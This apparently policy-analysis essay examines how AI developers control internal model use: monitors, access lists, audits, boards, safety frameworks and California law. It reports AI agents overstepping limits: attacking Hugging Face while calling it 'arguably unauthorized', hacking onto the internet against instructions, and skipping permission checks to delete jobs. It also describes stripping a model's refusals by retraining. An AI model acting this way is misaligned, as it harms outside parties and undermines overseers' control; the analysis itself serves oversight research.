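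OpenAI concedes that the safeguards its customers get would have helped. It later repeated the test with a customer product's harness and system prompt, and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in its blog post but as Codex in its technical report. It also found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

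Both findings come from OpenAI itself, and the second is probably too favourable because the company improved its monitors after the incident by looking for exactly this kind of behaviour. The monitors might do worse against a new kind of attack. The technical report also calls the harness experiments preliminary.

OpenAI had a sound reason to turn off a classifier that blocks hacking, because it would have ruined a test of hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, which doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI could have watched these agents during the test, and it now requires monitoring for every test and reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Before the incident, it had monitored most of its staff's everyday coding more closely than a hacking test with the filters off.

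### Tests and everyday use

Nobody at OpenAI told a model to attack Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. On this view, the problem was a badly contained test, which better isolation can fix, and the incident reveals little about the risks of employees using models to write software.

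Fortune (2026) went further in July and suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the records that OpenAI published in August make it hard to accept that the AI did not know. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Others declined to take part because it was unethical, which also suggests that the models had kept some of their trained limits.

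The agents' purpose makes little difference to the people whose systems they entered. Transformer accepts that companies routinely stress-test unreleased products, usually without harming anyone else, and compares this to a carmaker letting its staff race modified trucks in a closed arena. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face attack was more like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers.

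None of these accounts describes an employee using an unrestricted model to attack an outsider, so the reply that these were tests is right in an important respect. It would be a mistake to cite Hugging Face as proof that staff abuse their access.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet with information from links it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to break through to the internet. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, agents doing unrelated research work used exposed login details to set up a small application on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this event and the main attack were connected.

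Models in wider internal use have also ignored instructions. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and gave it back to staff. It seems not to have told the public about the incident for at least ten weeks. One employee called the model "a well loved system" and said its removal had slowed internal work, so staff had probably come to rely on it.

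The Mythos Preview incidents, which also occurred during wider staff use, mainly harmed Anthropic. The clearest harm to outsiders came from OpenAI's test, which had weaker safeguards and deliberately offensive tasks.

Everyday use might still cause more harm in total because there is so much of it. At a hypothetical rate of one action in 100 million harming an outsider, a company whose agents took a billion actions a month would cause ten such incidents a month. To estimate the real rate, outsiders would need to know the total number of actions and how many were harmful, including those the company's monitors missed. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it released six at the time, according to The Business Times.

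## Who inside the company is constrained, executives included

A developer could catch every AI agent that strays from its task and still miss an employee who deliberately gives an agent a harmful task. To judge how well a company guards against this, an outsider would need to know who can use its strongest internal model and its helpful-only versions, and who grants that access. It would also help to know what the company logs, who reads the logs, and whether anyone can exempt themselves.

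The public record only partly shows who inside a company is constrained. Anthropic opened its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to its staff at large. Less is known about who can use the helpful-only versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with publishing an inventory of its internal models in February 2026, but the inventory seems to group variants under the name of the model they came from. Such a list doesn't show how many unrestricted variants exist or who may use them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access to internal models, how senior they are, and which uses the company forbids.

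### The case for trusting staff

Companies have a reasonable case for giving employees more freedom than customers. A developer knows who its employees are and can check their backgrounds before hiring them. It can also dismiss them, sue them for breaking their contracts or report them to the police. A stranger who opens an account under a false name risks little more than losing the account.

Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion in October 2025, an average of $11 million per person.

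The small number of employees also makes it less likely that one of them is malicious. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model to cause serious harm. A company with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such customers. If it had 5,000 employees, the chance that at least one of them was such a person would be about 5 per cent. For the two groups to pose the same expected risk, a malicious insider would have to do 20,000 times as much damage as a malicious customer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might sensibly focus most of its effort on outsiders.

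The argument is weaker for executives. They can have the widest access and the most computing power, so one of them could do much more damage. They also run the organisation that enforces everyone else's contract. If a chief executive misuses a model, only the board, shareholders and the courts can hold them to account.

It also assumes that internal users are few and well vetted, which has not always been true. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the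 less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. The models may still have refused harmful requests, as they were trained to. But Anthropic had given tens of thousands of contractors an exemption designed for its own staff, and without logs it would be hard to find out what they did with it. The setting also suggests that at least some employees were working without these classifiers.

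### Access lists and second approvals

An access list keeps a model away from staff who don't need it, and leaves fewer people to investigate if something goes wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels, with permissions that depend on an employee's role. Anyone who wanted access to model weights would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get an employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic said many of its planned security measures were already in place.

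Requiring a second person's approval stops someone from acting alone, whether out of malice or carelessness. But requiring it for access to the weights mainly protects against theft, because an employee can misuse a model through an ordinary chat window without that access.

These controls also depend on the second person being free to refuse. Suppose 5 per cent of employees would approve an improper request. If the company assigns the approver at random, the request has a 5 per cent chance of success. An executive who can ask 30 subordinates in turn has a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one who agrees, and an executive who can appoint the approver may need to ask only once.

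The calculation leaves out the risk of being reported, which rises with every refusal. It also treats the employees' decisions as independent, although one person's refusal might encourage others to refuse. Even so, a second approval is a much stronger check if the person who asks for access cannot choose, promote or dismiss the person who grants it.

### Automated review of what staff do

Companies can use AI to read far more logs than people could. This can expose an employee who, for example, repeatedly asks about pathogens or copies unusual amounts of code. It works only if the company logs the activity and someone acts on the alerts.

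An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use and the limitations of that monitoring. An incident Anthropic disclosed at the time shows how serious these limitations can be. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically reviewed gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic noticed the problem only because the jobs had disappeared.

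Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its automated review still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

Nothing suggests that this employee meant harm or had arranged to avoid monitoring, but someone who did want to avoid it could have used the same gap. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. Controls designed to prevent accidents may not stop someone who looks for a way around them.

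According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein, an outside tester from METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic plans to go much further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets out a plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. The company calls this "eyes on everything". If the plan succeeds, an ordinary employee would find it hard to misuse a model unnoticed. A senior executive might still be able to exclude an account, change what the system looks for or decide that an alert needs no action. To prevent this, the company would have to send alerts about executives to someone outside their control.

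### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and they check whether its controls work in practice. Listed companies and banks have used them for decades. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain how AI developers could do the same. Auditors could test access controls and logging, and examine how the board oversees risk and who can override a safety decision.

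An audit can find faults that everyone has stopped noticing. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to test whether logs on live systems capture the relevant activity. Such a test might have exposed Anthropic's missing contractor logs well before 11 months had passed. Audits can also deter misconduct, since people have reason to be more careful when they expect someone to check their work.

Auditors are poorly placed to stop an urgent abuse because they often work on an annual or quarterly cycle, and a person with an unrestricted model could do a lot of harm between audits. Continuous audits would shorten the delay, but they would cost more and give auditors more sensitive information.

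The direct line to the board protects auditors from the managers they examine. It protects them less if the chief executive effectively picks the head of audit, sets the budget or dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An outside audit firm should be more independent, but hiring one would let more outsiders see the company's secrets.

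In a December 2025 paper, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers extended to company-wide governance. Most outside evaluators tested particular models or safeguards. Anthropic is a partial exception, because its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to an outside review about once a year of whether it follows the policy's main procedures. The reviewers will not assess whether the resulting decisions were right.

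### The board

A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, which nobody lower in the company can do. But directors meet only occasionally and depend heavily on executives for information.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

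Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is an improvement because executives no longer have the final say over who reviews their work.

A board may also find it difficult to use its formal powers. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023 because they believed he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of those directors lost their seats. The dispute was not about misuse of a model, and the employees may have had good reasons to support him, but it shows how hard it can be for a board to remove a popular chief executive on whom the company depends.

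Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can remove the directors who would have to restrain him.

### Staff who report misconduct

Employees may still notice and report violations when formal controls fail. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, with options including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of the reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

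Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Version 3.0 has no matching rule for reports about the CEO. Anthropic's separate, more detailed policy on reporting and retaliation may cover such cases, but the same rule should apply to both jobs.

Even a good reporting system depends on people who witness misconduct. An executive who once needed a team of programmers for a secret project might be able to do it with a few people and a large number of AI agents. Those few people would probably be loyal. Their shares, which give them a reason to behave well, could also give them a reason to keep quiet, because they might lose millions by speaking out.

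### Insiders whom security standards leave out

Anthropic has explicitly limited how far its own security standard can fill these gaps. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect model weights from theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" or insiders whom a state had compromised. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

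Anthropic called this a minor revision. It made the change in May 2025, the same month it first released a model with the matching safeguards against biological weapons. Excluding these insiders may have been the honest choice, because a skilled engineer who has legitimate access and knows how the defences work is extremely hard to stop. But compliance with the standard was therefore no evidence of protection against such a person.

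*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and that level should probably be enough to stop "insider threats". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's footnote, unless RAND means less capable insiders. Either way, a standard designed to prevent theft offers little protection against an executive who misuses a model inside the company, because the executive doesn't need to steal anything.

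Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that companies across the industry have controls on the ability of all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around rules on internal use. The aim is that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use AI to do much more catastrophic harm than they could without it. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 change does not mention executives.

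The recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's researchers or has helped to double the pace of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which would put the company close to that point. But Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers stop to add protections while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing development, but a much less persuasive one against restricting the CEO's use of a helpful-only model, because the restriction would take very little time.

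Version 3.0 does not specify whether the CEO can use such a model, who would have to approve that use, or who would read the logs. There also seems to be no public evidence of how executives at any leading developer use unrestricted models, or of whether anyone has refused them access. Outsiders therefore have to trust executives to restrain themselves, though the lack of evidence is no reason to suspect abuse.

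### A model that refuses its own developer

Anthropic has also tried to build a check into the model. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a statement of the values and character it tries to give the model through training. Anthropic uses it to tell Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company reasons that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse, so if AI does the work of those others, it must be able to refuse too.

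Training a model to refuse has an advantage over the other controls, because a chief executive can't sway a model, as they might an employee, with a promotion, a threat to their career or an appeal to loyalty to old colleagues. If the training works, the model refuses the chief executive just as it would the most junior employee.

Training a model on a constitution of this kind gives it a strong tendency to follow the principles, but that tendency can fail in unfamiliar situations. At Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because it was unethical, while others carried on. A model may also fail to recognise what it is helping with, because an executive could divide a plan into pieces that each look like ordinary legal, technical or financial work.

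Someone with enough access can avoid the refusal, most easily by using a helpful-only version of the model. When Anthropic published the constitution, it said it had written the document for its main, generally available models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Snapshots from early in training could also work, since they may not have learned the principles yet.

A person who controls the training system can also retrain the finished model. They would pair examples of forbidden requests with helpful answers and adjust the weights until the model gives similar answers. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. The new version would keep most of its abilities but lose some or all of its refusals. The same person could even train it to obey only them.

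In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls on developers to account for both internal tools with fewer restrictions and "unauthorized modification of models". In its August report, it argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Such misalignment would presumably include a model that someone had secretly trained to serve their own interests.

Who is constrained depends largely on who can authorise a change to a model. If an engineer retrains a model in secret, the company can treat it as a breach of the rules, but the same change may count as authorised if the chief executive orders it through official channels.

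Because the constitution is public, outsiders at least have something to compare the training with. Anthropic plans to have AI review its logs, in part to search for training that departs from the constitution. The company would control that review too, so an outside check would be worth more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, but they could catch such a departure only if they can see the training records and the unrestricted models.

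## Whether company safety policies cover internal use

Most leading AI developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the precautions that apply when a model reaches certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of these policies in December 2025. The policies limit internal use only if the precautions start by the time staff begin using a model. If the precautions start at release, a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking its own rules.

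METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for holding back a deployment, and eight for halting development. The policies differ considerably in how they treat the period between the end of training and the release, when staff have the model and the public does not.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help with making a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

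According to the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A High model also needs security controls during development, but these mainly guard against theft. An employee could therefore use a High model, such as one that helps novices make known biological weapons, before OpenAI has finished the safeguards required for release to customers.

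This makes some sense, because the main danger from a High model is that many strangers could use it. At the Critical level, a single misuse or escape might be catastrophic, so the number of users matters less.

Safeguards that begin at release are poorly suited to the risk from AI self-improvement, because they start after the most important use has begun. A model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company that built it, and selling it to customers may add little to that risk.

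OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does treat misalignment during internal use as a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, called this much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment. But it found the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate and pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered them. It also objected that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

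OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

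In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework. It had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it wanted a broader approach. It has since announced new requirements in a series of blog posts.

The August post describes OpenAI's monitoring. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

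In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

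In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. During internal deployment, staff can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies less on isolation than it does during research, and more on the model's alignment and live monitoring.

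This is a real change from the April 2025 framework, because a model now needs a safety review before employees use it for practical work, even if it is not Critical. But OpenAI conducts the review itself. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may become involved, but OpenAI does not promise this in every case. A company can also drop a practice described in a blog post more quietly than a rule in a versioned policy.

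### Anthropic since version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required specific safeguards for models that reached set capability thresholds, much as OpenAI's policy did. Version 3.0 relies more on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers its models pose and argues that it is managing them.

These reports cover internal use in some depth. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the unreleased Model 2 as well as Mythos 5, and describes a review process before internal deployment. Anthropic also argues that catastrophic harm caused by a misaligned model is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. If that is right, a policy that took effect only at release would not cover the more dangerous setting.

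The policy has become weaker in another way. In criticisms reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. He adds that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate document that supplements the policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

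Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including aggressive biology filters and the delay of Mythos. These decisions are relevant to whether Anthropic can be trusted, but they concerned particular models, and Calvin's complaint was that the company was no longer required to make such choices.

Anthropic's current policy covers internal use in more detail than OpenAI's 2025 framework, but it commits the company to less. Anthropic has to assess the risk and explain its reasoning. It has dropped much of its earlier promise to stop if the assessment goes badly.

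### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The table compares the five companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the policies in force in December 2025, which may have changed since.

| Policy | Before release | For internal use | Threshold for AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Safeguards at High | Safeguards at Critical; security controls and some misalignment safeguards at High | Yes |
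| OpenAI, practice announced in November 2026 | Safety review | Safety review before staff use the model for practical work | Not specified in the announcement |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | Risk assessment, with no fixed duty to stop | Risk assessment also covers unreleased models; review before internal deployment | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Safety review at its critical levels | Safety review before large-scale use at advanced levels of AI R&D | Yes |
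| Meta | No release at high risk | Small research team only at high risk; development stops at critical risk if Meta cannot reduce it | No |
| xAI | Conditions for holding back deployment | No conditions for halting development | No |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025, version 3.0 of its safety policy extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for machine-learning research. This is better targeted than OpenAI's 2025 rule because it applies to the kind of internal use that could speed up AI development.

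Meta's policy is supposed to restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team, but it covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A Meta model that automated most of the company's AI research would not reach any threshold unless it was also dangerous in one of those areas. The thresholds also depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched its competitors might not reach them.

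xAI's policy lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", as METR quotes it. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and METR credits it with conditions for holding back a deployment but lists none for halting development. Of the five companies, xAI committed itself to the least before release.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers directly about internal use, including whether outside testers had completed their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment". A company could answer "before", "after" or "partial", or give its own explanation. "Partial" meant that testers had finished all outside evaluations of the model's awareness of its own situation, its tendency to scheme (to pursue hidden goals) and its ability to hack before staff got the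 model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records one "partial" answer and one "after" in the July 2025 round. Another round listed OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not Meta. Three companies answered the question in that round, and each chose a different option, so at least one developer was letting staff use a model widely before outsiders had finished testing it.

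The Future of Life Institute also asked what level of safety testing companies required before broad internal deployment. The options were:

- no formal risk management
- formal risk management with weaker requirements than for release, covering situational awareness, scheming, hacking and AI R&D
- the same requirements as for release, covering situational awareness, scheming and hacking
- the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment in general

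One company had no formal requirements for internal use, while another claimed to make the same effort for internal and external use. A third, OpenAI, cited its Preparedness Framework, which it said would require extra safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it released them. It had no Critical models at the time, so this requirement did not yet affect anything its staff were using.

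OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and eleven days later it was still promising the update. It confirmed the Critical rating in September. OpenAI restricted work with Astra quickly, so it followed the substance of the rule more closely than its own timetable for revising the rule.

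A third question was about safeguards for internal use. Two companies gave staff only temporary access to helpful-only models, and only for a legitimate research need. One of them also required protections against misuse when staff ran a model, and the other logged all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. A third company wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and the type of harm. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer.

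None of the four companies selected the survey option for analysing all internal interactions for harmful or unexpected activity. Within about a year, OpenAI and Anthropic were both monitoring most of their internal agents. That is fast progress, although the survey answers were self-reported and the Hugging Face attack prompted much of OpenAI's expansion of monitoring.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

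A policy with good thresholds still depends on someone noticing when a model crosses one. Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D is a useful test case because an outside organisation has checked the company's judgement about whether a model has crossed it.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

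In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The risk report covered events up to 15 July. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not.

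Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. METR read the private version of the report and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. After reading her colleagues' investigation and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Zvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

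Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Anthropic's pace could have doubled compared with its own past, or it could be double what it would be today without AI. These are different measurements. If x is today's pace as a multiple of the old one, and AI is responsible for a share a of the increase, then AI multiplies today's pace by:

m = x / (1 + (1 − a)(x − 1))

METR's best guesses are 2 for x and 0.8 for a, which makes m about 1.7. Anthropic would then be making two years of progress in one, but AI alone would not have doubled its speed. If a stayed at 0.8, x would have to be about 2.7 for m to reach 2. METR's range for x is 1.3 to 3, so this is possible.

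Anthropic and METR could therefore honestly reach different conclusions from the same data. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix the baseline and the method before measuring. Anthropic changed this threshold between its previous risk report and the August one. It disclosed the change, and there can be good reasons to revise a threshold that is hard to measure. But a revision deserves more suspicion when the company is already close to the threshold.

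METR had found problems with Anthropic's self-assessment before. When METR reviewed the corresponding section of the February 2026 report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's autumn assessment suggests that such a speedup did happen.

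Self-assessment has an advantage because the developer has the data and knows how its research works. Anthropic also deserves credit for inviting a critic in and sharing more than METR expected. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the company's redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat. He has promised an analysis that is also meant to cover how well Anthropic follows its policy.

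A company has a conflict of interest when it decides whether it has crossed the threshold, because it also has to pay for the precautions. An outside review helps only if it comes in time. METR published its findings 16 weeks after the end of the period covered by the August report, and by then Anthropic's staff had been using the newer Model 4 for more than a month.

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a better rule for uncertain cases, which is to take precautions unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be Critical, but that was enough for it to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. Some precautions will turn out to be unnecessary under this rule, but developers won't have to settle a difficult argument about measurement before acting.

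OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its internal use. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to check whether models have tried to work against their developers during internal use. The assessors can look at unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and they may explain how the redactions affect their conclusions.

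Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### When developers restricted themselves

Developers have sometimes done more than their policies or the law required. OpenAI withdrew the long-horizon model (one built to work on a task for a long time) that had posted its benchmark results on GitHub. Transformer points out that no law required the withdrawal, and one OpenAI employee considered it a good sign for safety.

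The Hugging Face attack in July led to much broader restrictions. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant amount of work with Astra was waiting to move to more secure systems.

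OpenAI reports that these measures were very costly and delayed its research. But they mainly restricted training and testing. OpenAI did not announce a general halt to its employees' everyday use of models, and the two-week pause did not remove their access to models they already had.

Anthropic imposed similar restrictions that summer. After it found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, it paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and briefly paused its internal hacking tests. When the external tests resumed, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked attempts to escape a test and alerted a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

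OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models, along with other work in which they used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop the output of models doing research work.

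If the September halt included employees' coding agents, it is the closest OpenAI has come to a general pause in internal use of its best models. The halt also suggests that the monitoring OpenAI added in August worked better than its earlier checks, which had let the Hugging Face attack continue for days.

During this pause, news also came that OpenAI had called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version before post-training, to train it further.

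This may be a sensible way to deal with a faulty model. If the bad behaviour came from post-training, OpenAI could repeat that stage and keep the expensive base model. Keeping the base model in a sealed environment is also much safer than giving the finished model to millions of people.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public but could continue to benefit from its base model. Its reason for cancelling the release, that the model exceeded its authority, also applied to use by staff, because such a model is at least as worrying when it can reach the company's code and infrastructure as when it runs on a customer's computer. It is unclear whether OpenAI also stopped its employees from using GPT-6.1 Astra for practical work. If it did, staff and the public were under the same restriction on that model.

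On 30 November, Anthropic announced a more direct limit on internal use. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones and delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay in training. Anthropic used the extra time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

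The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and the cycle gets faster. Suppose it takes 60 days to produce a new model, and the work cannot begin until the previous model is available for research. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and slow progress by about 19 per cent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

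The wait would matter more if AI could build its successor very quickly. A company that waited 14 days each time could still complete no more than about 26 cycles a year. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six. Anthropic has therefore adopted a much weaker limit than its chief executive considers right, though it may lengthen the wait over time.

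## Whether the law reaches a developer's own use

No law requires Anthropic's 14-day wait, so the company can shorten or drop it at any time. Laws in California and New York impose some duties on a developer's internal use of its models, and European law may too. The two state laws mostly require a developer to assess its own risks and report on them confidentially. Neither forbids a developer to give its staff a model it considers too dangerous for the public.

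### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

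Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means "to make a frontier model available to a third party". A company that gives a model only to its own staff therefore hasn't deployed it, however many of them use it. Giving the model to outside evaluators doesn't count as deployment either. A developer has to publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, only when it deploys a new model.

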